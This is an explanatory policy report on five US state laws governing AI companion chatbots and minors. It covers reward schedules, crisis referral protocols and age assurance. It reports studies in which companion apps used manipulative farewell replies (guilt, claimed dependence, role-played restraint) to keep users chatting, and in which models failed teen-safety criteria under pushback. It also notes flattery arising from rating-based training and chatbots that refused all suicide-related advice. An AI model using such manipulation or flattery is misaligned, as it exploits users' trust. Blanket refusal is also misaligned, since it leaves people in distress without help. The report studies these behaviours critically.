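A variable-ratio schedule gives rewards after an unpredictable number of responses. An app might give a child a coin after three messages, then 19, then eight. Such schedules produce more frequent and sustained responses than rewarding every response, and the behaviour lasts longer after the rewards end, according to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*. A child who gets a coin after every tenth message will soon notice if the coins stop. When the coins are unpredictable, a long run without one feels like an ordinary wait, so she may keep going.

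One explanation involves dopamine, a brain chemical that helps signal the difference between an expected reward and the actual one. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* explains that this difference never disappears when a reward remains uncertain, so the signal can persist no matter how often the situation recurs.

Animal experiments suggest that the reward schedule itself matters. In *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, rats pressed a lever for saccharin in 55 daily sessions. Some received it after every 20th press and others after an unpredictable number. When researchers later gave both groups a low dose of amphetamine, the rats used to unpredictable rewards showed a 50% greater movement response. There is less evidence about people. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational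 ones to unlearn a response that no longer pays, but it also cites a warning that evidence on this mechanism in gambling is sparse. None of this research tested teenagers with chatbots.

Companion apps do use such rewards. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular apps in November 2025. Linky had slot-machine games and "gacha" games, in which users spend in-app currency to draw random cards of varying rarity. Linky, Replika and Paradot gave users currency for opening the app each day and had levels that tracked the "relationship" with a character.

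The slot machine probably breaks the rule in Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa if the state can prove the company meant to increase engagement. A gacha game is a less clear case because every draw delivers a card and only the card's value is unpredictable. The daily bonus is lawful in those three states because it arrives on schedule. Oregon's rule would probably cover all three features, since it applies to rewards delivered "on a variable schedule or otherwise" to maximise the time a minor spends with the chatbot.

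### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The rules on leaving have the most direct research behind them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them classified the replies. (The abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but they came from a script.)

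Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is designed for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and the second most common was to imply that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned. Some replies described physically holding the user back.

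De Freitas and his co-authors then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once by pressing a prominent button.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds spent | Extra messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |
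| "You're leaving already?" and a complaint that they had only just met | 43 | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user had not given an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let them go | 63 | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 |

The paper reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the effect on people's time was less than a minute and a half. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to go, and many wrote politely even to a chatbot that was trying to restrain them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes in its review of similar research that people who recognise manipulation may still fail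 to resist it, which is a reason to restrict the tactic instead of only warning teenagers about it.

"One more thing", the most effective reply at keeping a user in the chat, may also be the easiest to defend in court. Oregon's rule covers distress, loneliness, abandonment and attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, and the reply does none of these. Washington's rule on distress doesn't cover it either, although the state's separate ban on statements designed to discourage breaks might. Hawaii's ban on outputs that discourage a minor from leaving fits best. In Idaho and Iowa, "I need you" counts as simulated dependence, but "You're leaving already?" probably doesn't.

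The study is limited as evidence for laws about minors. Its participants averaged 42 years old and had only just started using the chatbot. A second experiment found the same effect after five minutes of chat as after 15, but neither resembles a relationship of several months. In three sets of chat data, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, though the share passed half in some of the longest. A rule that applies when users signal that they want to leave therefore matters most for the heaviest users.

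### What "reasonable measures" could involve

The laws do not specify which technical measures are reasonable. The cheapest is a written instruction, placed before every conversation, stating that the user is a teenager and listing what the model should avoid. An operator can also train the model further by rewarding suitable replies and penalising bad ones. This may have to undo the effects of earlier training, because models trained on users' ratings tend to flatter users.

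Filters are separate programs that check a user's message before the model sees it, or the model's reply before the user does. They could handle goodbyes fairly easily. De Freitas and his co-authors used a list of 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", to find farewells in chat data, and an operator could use a similar list to replace the model's reply with a plain "Bye!" Companies can also combine these measures in a separate version for teenagers, without image generation or romantic characters, but this protects only the teenagers they identify.

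Most of the limits on what a chatbot says require companies only to take reasonable measures. The Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa bills ban unpredictable rewards outright, which is fair because ordinary program code, not the model, awards the points. Hawaii's ban on discouraging a minor from leaving is also absolute, but it covers the model's own words, so a single reply pressing a minor to stay could violate it however careful the company had been.

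### How often safeguards fail

The best recent evidence is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 AI models in 32,555 simulated conversations. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, and a language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17. At key points the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager accept a limit in one copy and push back in another. They ran everything with and without an instruction that gave the tested model the user's age and told it to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence.

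| Failure rate | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 safety criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |

The instruction helped, but many replies improved only from failing to partly adequate. On emotional dependence, 67% of replies were partly adequate with the instruction, and fewer than one in five seem to have met the standard in full. Even with the instruction, models' overall failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

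Models failed more often when the simulated teenager resisted. Without the instruction, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the teenager turned down outside help and by 8.8 points when the teenager pushed back on a limit. With the instruction, turning down help raised the rate by only 1.6 points. The reasoning that some models produced before replying suggests that when they noticed a risk but skipped a required step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused.

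These rates do not show how often a teenager will receive a bad reply. Mock and colleagues counted a model as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, and another language model did the scoring. They tested models through developers' interfaces, without all the filters a finished product may have. But the test may also have been too easy, because conversations ended after at most 20 exchanges. When a teenager has talked to the same character for months, the long history of affectionate messages may influence the model more than an instruction written at the start.

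A written instruction takes almost no effort to add and cut failures on emotional dependence by more than two-thirds, so a company that omits one would struggle to call its measures reasonable. A company that relies only on a written instruction would also be in a weak position, particularly if it tests only opening replies.

### Three hard cases

In all five states, a chatbot should be allowed to help a 14-year-old write a nonsexual short story in which two classmates fall in love, because the romance is between the characters and not between the chatbot and the user. Rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with the chatbot as Romeo is less clearly lawful, because the chatbot would be speaking words of love to a minor. A sensible court would treat this as acting in a play, but none of the laws has an exception for drama, so a cautious company might block the scene.

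Sex education is safest where the rules are narrow. A 15-year-old who asks how contraception works can get a frank written answer in Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa or Oregon, because explaining sex is different from urging someone to have it. Washington's act does not define "sexually explicit content" or exempt health information. A company could reasonably conclude that factual answers are allowed, but refusing carries less risk of a lawsuit. Many safety tests also reward refusals. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) criticises this reliance on refusal and argues that some tests flag too many prompts as problematic.

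Warm praise for a lonely child is the hardest case. A kind adult might say "It took courage to tell me that", and it would be absurd to call that manipulation. It would look more like manipulation if a chatbot said it after every message and its company had found that this kept children online. Washington's test depends on whether praise is excessive and what it is designed to do. Oregon's rule is broader, because it covers a system of "affirmations" intended to reinforce behaviour. Read literally, that could include a companion that praises a child each time he practises reading. A court could decide that ordinary encouragement is not a "system", but companies won't know until a court rules on the question.

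### Tools for parents

The Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa bills require parental tools, while the Oregon and Washington bills do not. Hawaii's bill requires tools that let minors of any age and their parents manage screen time and account settings. The Idaho and Iowa bills require tools for managing privacy and account settings, but guarantee them to parents only if the child is under 13, and the most popular chatbots officially do not admit children that young. For teenagers, companies must offer parents the tools "as appropriate based on relevant risks", which leaves much of the decision to the company.

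None of the three laws requires a company to show parents what their child has written or to alert them to a worrying conversation. This protects a teenager who confides in a chatbot about trouble at home, but a parent could set a one-hour limit and never learn that their child spent the hour on romantic role-play.

Many parents may not use the tools. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) found that families were more likely to have household rules than technical controls for every type of device it asked about. Distrust may be part of the reason, since only 27% of parents thought technology companies were effective at protecting children from harmful content. Parents also cannot manage an account they don't know exists, and most of the young people in RAND's survey who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody.

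## What must happen when a user mentions suicide?

All five laws require operators to have a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide and referring the user to help. The duty protects users of every age, so a company cannot avoid it by arguing that it did not know a user was a minor. Idaho and Iowa require little beyond reasonable efforts to refer people to a crisis service. Of the five states, only Oregon also regulates what happens when someone keeps talking about suicide after the referral.

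Recent tests suggest that most chatbots will point a person in obvious danger towards human help. They are less reliable when someone only hints at suicide, and they often do little to calm the person down. Companies in Oregon, Washington and Hawaii will also have to report how many referrals they make, but that number is a poor guide to how many users are suicidal.

### From detection to referral

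Suppose a 40-year-old man tells a companion chatbot that his family would be better off without him. He hasn't used the word "suicide", so a simple word list would probably miss the message. The language model that writes the replies may still recognize his meaning. Some operators also run a classifier, a separate AI model that scans conversations for signs of risk. In December 2025, Anthropic described the classifier it uses for its chatbot, Claude. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, the Claude website shows a banner with ways to reach a helpline.

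*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage classifier in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The first stage flags any message that might indicate risk, and a slower model then checks the flagged messages. If the second model confirms a risk of suicide, the app displays crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. OpenAI uses summaries of earlier conversations to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up over several chats.

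The next step is a referral, which in the US usually means 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline that anyone can call or text. Oregon requires the chatbot to give the lifeline's contact details and a link. If the operator has identified the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer-support line instead.

If the man replies that he isn't going to call anyone, Oregon requires the operator to have a plan for "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices. The act does not describe the plan, but the chatbot could ask whether he is safe tonight and help him think of someone to contact. The operator could also involve a person, as OpenAI does with its Trusted Contact feature. Trained staff review a worrying conversation and, if they think the danger may be serious, alert someone the user chose in advance, without sharing the chat. None of the five laws requires a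 step like this.

They also do not require a chatbot to end the conversation. Oregon's act contains no duty to interrupt the conversation when necessary, although the law firm Miller Nash lists one in its summary of the act.

### How the five protocols differ

| | Idaho | Iowa | Oregon | Washington | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Suicidal thoughts | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
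| Standard for detection | None stated | None stated | Evidence-based methods | Reasonable methods | Evidence-based methods of measuring risk |
| Referral | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts | 988, or a youth line for users under 25 | Crisis resources, including a hotline or text line | Reasonable efforts |
| If the user continues | No rule | No rule | Further intervention based on clinical practice | No rule | No rule |
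| Harmful content | No rule | No rule | Protocol must prevent encouragement | Reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it | No direct rule, but operators must report their protocol |
| Referral count | None | None | Published yearly | Published for the preceding year | Sent to the health department from 2028 |

Under Idaho's bill, the protocol needs to cover only suicidal thoughts, so a user who self-injures but does not want to die may get no referral. Washington's protocol is the broadest and, with good reason, includes eating disorders. When Stamatis and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a published set of risky prompts, it gave harmful replies to 54% of those about eating disorders, compared with 29% of those about suicide and self-harm. But Washington's rule on harmful content mentions only self-harm, which the act defines as intentional self-injury, so it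 is unclear whether advice on extreme dieting would breach the rule.

Oregon and Hawaii both require "evidence-based" methods without defining them. Hanson, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no method for predicting suicide outside clinical settings that is both scalable and highly accurate. The article describes a test in which a chatbot mistook a user's vague thoughts about death for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

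Hawaii's standard may be harder to meet than Oregon's because it requires operators to measure risk as well as detect it. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found that chatbots matched clinicians adequately when risk was very low or very high, but not at levels in between. In a study of cases involving veterans, three chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. These were models from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, so current ones may do better. An operator's safest course is probably to adapt a questionnaire that clinicians already use.

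Detecting mentions of suicide also creates sensitive data. Hanson points out that a conclusion about someone's mental state counts as health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act, which heavily restricts its use. An operator can reduce the conflict with this law by deleting each flag after showing the banner and keeping only a count.

### How chatbots respond in tests

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent five models 30 questions, 100 times each. They did this through both the companies' consumer products and the interface developers use to build other products. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question.

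For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and set out what a good reply should contain. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), mental health professionals played fictional clients who revealed one risk factor after another. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the company's tests of its own model.

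| Test | Material | Who judged the replies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor and colleagues | 30 questions, 5 models, 30,000 replies | A language model, checked against people on 300 replies | Direct answers to the most dangerous questions: 4.6% in consumer products, 24.8% through developer access |
| Rein and colleagues | 718 conversations, 25 models | Three language models, checked against three clinicians on 75 conversations | The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best met 88.4% |
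| Judd and colleagues | Seven risk factors, one open model, 829 replies | 43 clinicians and trainees | The model invited further talk less often as risk signals accumulated |
| OpenAI | Over 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-5 | Automated graders | 91% of replies met the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous version |

Cantor and colleagues found that, among direct answers to the two most dangerous groups of questions, 73.9% in consumer products included a crisis referral, compared with 64.4% through developer access. This gap matters for companion apps because many run on a larger company's model. A startup cannot assume that ChatGPT's safeguards come with the model, but the startup will have to comply with the crisis rules.

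Refusing to answer isn't always safe either. When a user asked for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, Grok's consumer product never gave a direct answer in 100 attempts, while the other four gave one at least 90% of the time. Even if a refusal includes a link to a helpline, a frightened person could easily take it as a rejection.

Rein and colleagues found that the models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted. Most of these failures were partial. In a sample of 200 such conversations, the model offered some route to human help in 94.5%, although in 18% its final reply included none. Most of these models would therefore meet the requirement in Idaho and Iowa, which is only to refer the user to help. The median model met only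 46% of the criteria for de-escalation.

Scores were almost identical for conversations with minors and with adults, and they did not improve as users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. One product gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations. Its filter was far more likely to block escalating conversations with agitated users than conversations about planning suicide, most of which the product answered.

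Longer replies tended to score higher because they had more chances to meet a criterion, and Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the total score reflects a clinician's overall judgment. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that Oregon's "clinical best practices" will be open to dispute.

### Why most alarms could be false

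Suicidal conversations make up a tiny share of general chatbot use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company warned that both estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

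Suicidal thoughts come up in so few conversations that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of a million conversations involve real suicidal thoughts, a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 real cases and 9,990 false ones.

| | Real suicidal thoughts | No suicidal thoughts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
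| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99% of conversations correctly, but only about 9% of its flags are correct. That share depends heavily on who uses the product. If 3% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts, as might happen on a mental health app, about three-quarters of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with Ash. An AI judge flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash's classifier had detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found real signs in only 80, so most of those flags were false alarms, but the classifier had still missed 80 conversations in which the user may have needed help. Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80, which strongly supports having more than one safeguard.

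Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker. Clinicians did not review conversations that the AI judge did not flag, so the true number of misses could be higher.

### What the referral counts will show

An operator that refers everyone its detector flags would report 10,940 referrals in the example above, nearly 11 times the number of conversations that involved suicidal thoughts. If it cut its false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, the count would fall to 1,949, although the same 950 people would still get help. If the detector instead caught only half of the suicidal users, the count would fall by only 4%, to 10,490. A regulator who saw only the totals could mistake the drop in false alarms for a failure to refer users, and could overlook a detector that missed half of the users at risk.

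Companies also deliberately refer people who are not suicidal. Under its published protocol, Anthropic also shows its banner when a user wants to help someone else in distress or is working on fiction about suicide. Both uses are sensible, but they complicate the count. Washington requires the number of "crisis referral notifications issued to users", which would include a novelist who saw the banner. Oregon counts referrals made under an operator's protocol for users who express suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent, so an operator there could exclude the novelist.

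None of the three states asks for the total number of conversations or users, so the referral counts can't be used to compare a large company with a small one. One person who sees the banner on ten nights could count as ten referrals, and the counts won't show whether anyone who saw the banner called.

According to the *SB 1546 Staff Measure Summary* (Hart, 2026), Oregon's original bill would have sent the counts to the state health authority, which would have published a summary. The final act instead requires operators to post the counts on a public website. Hawaii's reports go to its health department, and the act does not require the department to publish them. A full year of figures is unlikely before 2028 in any of the three states. Oregon's first report is due by the end of 2027 but covers the preceding calendar year, when the act was not yet in force.

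The published protocols may be more useful than the counts, because outsiders can read them and test whether the chatbot behaves as described. States could also ask clinicians to review a random sample of conversations, as Stamatis and colleagues did with flagged ones. Hawaii would first have to amend its act, which limits the reports to the items it lists.

### Whether referral helps

A hotline referral is easy to provide and can connect a user with a trained person. But the tests above measured whether chatbots offered help, not whether users accepted it or were safer afterwards. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 29 chatbots in which most provided emergency resources but often could not give accurate information about them. In another study, only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content.

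The main concern is that a chatbot will give a crisis line number and then withdraw. Judd and colleagues warn that users may feel dismissed or abandoned and become less likely to seek help again. They cite research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not create suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Treatments that address suicide directly also work better than those that avoid it. That research concerns human clinicians, so it is stronger evidence for talking openly about suicide than for doing so with a chatbot.

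Some users value these conversations. One of the three people who got no crisis resources from Ash wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away. A single comment is weak evidence, but if the chat ends, a user who has told nobody else could be left with no one to talk to.

Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found that only two of six models consistently invited users to keep talking. Sentio, whose researchers also worked on the study by Judd and colleagues, sees a case for both continuing the conversation and stopping it. Continuing may help someone feel supported until they reach a person, while stopping may be the more responsible choice when a system cannot ensure anyone's safety. Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and the Raine family alleges that ChatGPT made things worse by continuing.

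The better default is to refer the user and keep talking, especially since most flags in the example above are false alarms. A chatbot that stopped after every flag would cut off 9,990 people who were not suicidal, along with 950 who were. If it showed a banner and carried on, a false alarm would take a few seconds of the user's time. All five laws allow this approach, and Oregon's comes close to requiring it because it mandates further intervention.

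### Posing as a mental health professional

Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa also restrict claims that a chatbot provides professional mental health care. These rules protect adults as well as minors. Idaho's is the narrowest because it covers only statements that explicitly indicate the service is designed to provide such care. Iowa's covers anything that would lead a reasonable person to believe the service is designed to provide care that requires a licence. The Idaho and Iowa rules apply only if the operator "knowingly and intentionally" causes or programs the statement. Hawaii's rule does not mention intent.

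Suppose a user of a companion app creates a character called Dr. Anna, who tells a depressed teenager that she is a psychologist with 20 years of experience. In Idaho and Iowa, the operator could argue that it never intended the claim, and that a character's job does not describe what the service is designed to do. The argument about intent would be weaker if the operator knew about Dr. Anna and promoted her on its home page. In Hawaii, the dispute would probably be over whether the operator "caused" the statement by hosting the character.

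Government Technology reported that Washington's original bill would have required a notice that the chatbot was not a health care provider whenever someone sought health advice. The final act has no such rule, though Dr. Anna would still violate the act by claiming to be human. Oregon has no specific ban either, but its rule against misrepresenting a chatbot's capabilities to minors would probably cover her.

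The laws in Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa allow a chatbot to discuss depression with a teenager as long as nobody presents it as professional care. Colorado goes further by also restricting claims to be a dietitian or a lawyer, according to Tobey and colleagues, and Connecticut generally forbids offering minors an AI companion that could foreseeably provide mental health services.

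## How would a company know that a user is a minor?

None of the five laws requires age checks, so the limits on romance, sexual content and rewards apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor or, in most of the states, has good reason to think so. Washington's law also covers any chatbot directed to minors. A teenager who enters a false birth date may therefore get few of these protections until something else reveals her age.

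In February 2026, AVPA (2026), a trade body for companies that sell age checks, reported that no state required upfront age verification for general access to AI. Colorado, Georgia and California have since passed laws that will require companies to estimate or determine users' ages for at least some chatbots, starting in 2027.

### What counts as knowing

Suppose a 14-year-old signs up for a companion chatbot with a false birth date that makes her 22. Three weeks later, she tells the chatbot that she hates ninth grade, which American students usually start at 14.

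The Idaho bill uses the same test as Iowa's and Hawaii's, which is whether the operator knows or is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. A single remark about ninth grade probably isn't enough, because the user could be a teacher complaining about a class or an adult playing a ninth-grader in a story. The evidence is stronger if the user also mentions her learner's permit and her fifteenth birthday, and stronger still if the chatbot has stored "user is in ninth grade" in its memory and asks about her algebra test the next day. A company will struggle to argue that it didn't know a fact its product uses to personalise conversations.

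Oregon's test is easier to meet. It applies when a company "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, so it depends on the information the company has, not on how convinced the company is. The remark about ninth grade would probably be enough. In *The Rest of the West*, the Future of Privacy Forum calls this the broadest standard of the three West Coast laws and expects it to require companies to act on signals or inferences about age. Even so, a company needs some information before it has reason to believe that a user is a minor, and the act doesn't require it to look for any.

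Washington's law applies if the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, with no mention of reasonable certainty, so the remark carries less weight there than in the other four states. But if the chatbot is directed to minors, her false birth date makes no difference. The legislature did not define "directed to minors". Federal privacy rules use a similar phrase for services aimed at children under 13, and whether a service qualifies depends on factors such as its subject matter, characters and advertising. A court might take the same approach. A homework companion with a cartoon owl would clearly qualify, but a platform full of anime characters that attracts both 15-year-olds and 30-year-olds would be harder to classify.

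| Law | False birth date, no other evidence | One mention of ninth grade | Parent tells the company her age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, Iowa, Hawaii | Not protected as a minor | Probably not protected, unless other evidence supports it | Protected |
| Oregon | Not protected as a minor | Probably protected | Protected |
| Washington | Protected only if the chatbot is directed to minors | Doubtful, unless the chatbot is directed to minors | Protected |

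The acts also leave open whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. Employees never see most chats. An operator could argue that actual knowledge requires that a person know, while a plaintiff could answer that the company built the software to take in what users say and respond to it. Courts will probably have to decide, because companion chatbots collect personal details in nearly every conversation.

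### The incentive not to find out

A company that doesn't try to identify minors has fewer users whom it must legally protect as minors. If it builds a system that estimates ages, every result can become evidence of what it knew. An operator in Oregon whose system found a user 80% likely to be under 18 would have reason to believe that she is a minor. It would then have to remind her to take breaks and stop the chatbot from acting as her boyfriend. A competitor that never estimated ages could keep treating a similar user as an adult. Applying the rules to minors also costs a company money if they are among its product's most frequent users.

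Parrish Miller of the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which rates bills partly on whether they restrict the free market, pointed out that Idaho's bill did not specify how a service should determine a user's age. In contrast to the conclusion above about Washington's bill, the Reason Foundation argued that duties triggered by knowledge push operators towards age verification, because the bill was vague about the steps a company had to take.

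Companies have reasons both to check users' ages and to avoid checking, and which reasons are stronger probably depends on the state's standard for knowledge. A company that fears a jury will infer knowledge from its chat logs may prefer to check. That fear is most reasonable in Oregon, where one remark could trigger the duties. In the other states, a cautious lawyer might well advise against collecting users' ages. The laws' silence on age checks is hard to defend on child safety grounds, because a company that makes an honest effort to identify teenagers takes on more duties than one that doesn't.

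### Oklahoma's opposite approach

Oklahoma's SB 1521, as it stood in February, would have required companies to verify every user's age, which would have avoided disputes over whether a company knew that a user was a minor. Warren Hamilton, the sponsor, told The Frontier that companies would build age verification into registration, "freezing existing accounts until users provide verifiable age data". Companies would also have had to recheck ages periodically.

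This would have worked much better for the 14-year-old than any of the five enacted laws. She could not have registered by typing in a false birth date, and if she already had an account, she would have lost access to it until she proved her age. Rechecks would have helped catch an account that an adult had verified and then passed to a younger cousin. But a service with a million users would have had to lock out all of them on the first day, including the retired man who had chatted with the same character for two years, until they proved their age.

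The Hawaii Legislature made the opposite choice, finding against mandatory collection of identity documents. That finding states a purpose and does not prohibit the practice, so a company in Hawaii may still ask for a driver's licence. The finding might also guide a judge deciding how much a company must do to become "reasonably certain". Reading that phrase to require an ID check would be odd when the same act describes such checks as something to avoid.

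The choice between asking nobody and asking everybody for a document is a false one, because companies have several other ways to judge age.

### How age assurance works

A document check is the most familiar method. The user photographs a driver's licence or passport, software looks for signs of forgery, and the user often takes a selfie so that the software can compare the faces. A specialist firm usually runs the check and tells the chatbot company only whether the person passed. Documents work well for proving that a user is an adult but less well for identifying children, because most 14-year-olds have no driver's licence and a company can't tell a child from an adult who refuses to show a document.

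Other records can substitute for an ID. A credit card suggests that the holder is an adult, and a mobile phone company may know whether the person using a number is the adult account holder. An Iowa bill on obscene websites would accept financial documents that are reliable proxies for age. It also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving one fact without revealing anything else. For example, an app on the user's phone might hold a digital licence and prove to the chatbot company that the holder is over 18, without disclosing a name or birthday.

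Facial age estimation uses a model trained on photographs of people of known ages to estimate a user's age from a selfie. The user doesn't have to show a document or be identified. Prediction from behaviour doesn't require the user to submit anything. A model estimates whether people are under 18 from what they type, when they are online or how long they have had an account. The girl's remark about ninth grade is the sort of clue it could use.

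| Method | How a teenager might get past it | Adults likely to have trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Typing in a birth date | Type a different one | Almost none |
| Identity document | Borrow a sibling's, if nobody compares faces | People without a current document |
| Payment or phone record | Use a parent's card or phone plan | People without a credit card or their own phone plan |
| Facial estimation | Ask an older friend to take the selfie | People who look young |
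| Prediction from behaviour | Avoid mentioning school | Teachers, and adults with youthful interests |

Facial age estimation has been independently tested more extensively than other methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested six algorithms in 2024. On visa photographs, the best algorithm's estimates were off by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best in NIST's 2014 test. Error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's. Newer algorithms may be more accurate.

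Software that misjudges age by three years can still tell a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old, but it can mistake a 16-year-old for a 19-year-old. Companies can allow for this error by setting a higher threshold, for example by passing only users the software estimates to be 25 or older. Few 16-year-olds would then get through, but many 20-year-olds would have to prove their age in some other way.

Large companies have mostly chosen to estimate users' ages and ask for proof only when someone disputes the estimate. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT would estimate age from signals such as how long an account had existed and what time of day its owner was active, and would use its teenage settings when unsure. Adults mistaken for teenagers could correct the error by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking firm. Google began estimating ages in the US in 2025, using signals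 such as searches and the kinds of YouTube videos users watched, and let adults correct mistakes with an ID or a selfie. Character.AI said it would combine its own model with outside tools, including Persona's. Meta said in January 2026 that it would bar users from its AI characters if they had said they were teenagers or if it suspected they were, based on its age prediction.

These announcements describe methods, but a legislator can learn little about a method's error rate from its name. The legislator would need to know at least what share of minors each company's system misses and what share of adults it wrongly flags.

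### What the errors mean for a million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age prediction system correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are made up for illustration.

| | Flagged as a minor | Treated as an adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
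| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misses 10,000 minors, and a third of the people it flags are adults. As with suicide detection, that share depends on who uses the product. If only 2% of users were minors, nearly three-quarters of the people flagged by the same system would be adults.

A company can catch more minors by flagging people on weaker evidence. Suppose a service has 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, and this change raises the share of minors caught from 90% to 97% but also raises the share of adults flagged from 5% to 15%. The system would miss 3,000 minors instead of 10,000, but it would flag 135,000 adults instead of 45,000. It would therefore inconvenience about 13 more adults for each additional minor it caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged user.

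Whether an operator must act on such a flag could depend on the state's knowledge standard. In the original example, two flags in three are correct. That is surely a reason to believe that a flagged user is a minor, so an operator in Oregon would have to apply the protections. But it falls well short of reasonable certainty, so an operator in Idaho could argue that the flag alone gave it no duty to protect any of the 135,000 flagged users, even though 90,000 of them were minors. If the operator reports a confidence score for each user, that argument would be harder to make about users with the highest scores.

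### Privacy, breaches and exclusion

In the million-user example, verifying everyone could mean collecting documents from up to 900,000 adults. Predicting ages first and asking for proof only from adults who dispute a flag would require far fewer documents. If four-fifths of the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults sent one in, the company or its contractor would receive 36,000, or one for every 25 adults. The other 9,000 would accept the teenage version or leave.

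Even a smaller collection of ID documents is worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' IDs, many of them submitted to dispute a decision about the user's age. A company can greatly reduce this risk by deleting each document once it has checked the user's age, though users have to trust that it does so.

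ID checks pose a greater privacy risk on a companion chatbot than on most websites because of what people tell it. Someone may confide in a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or an affair only if the account doesn't carry their real name, and an ID check could link that name to the conversations. Behavioural prediction doesn't require a document, but it does require software to search those same conversations for signs of age. Facial estimation may be the least intrusive of the common methods if nobody keeps the picture.

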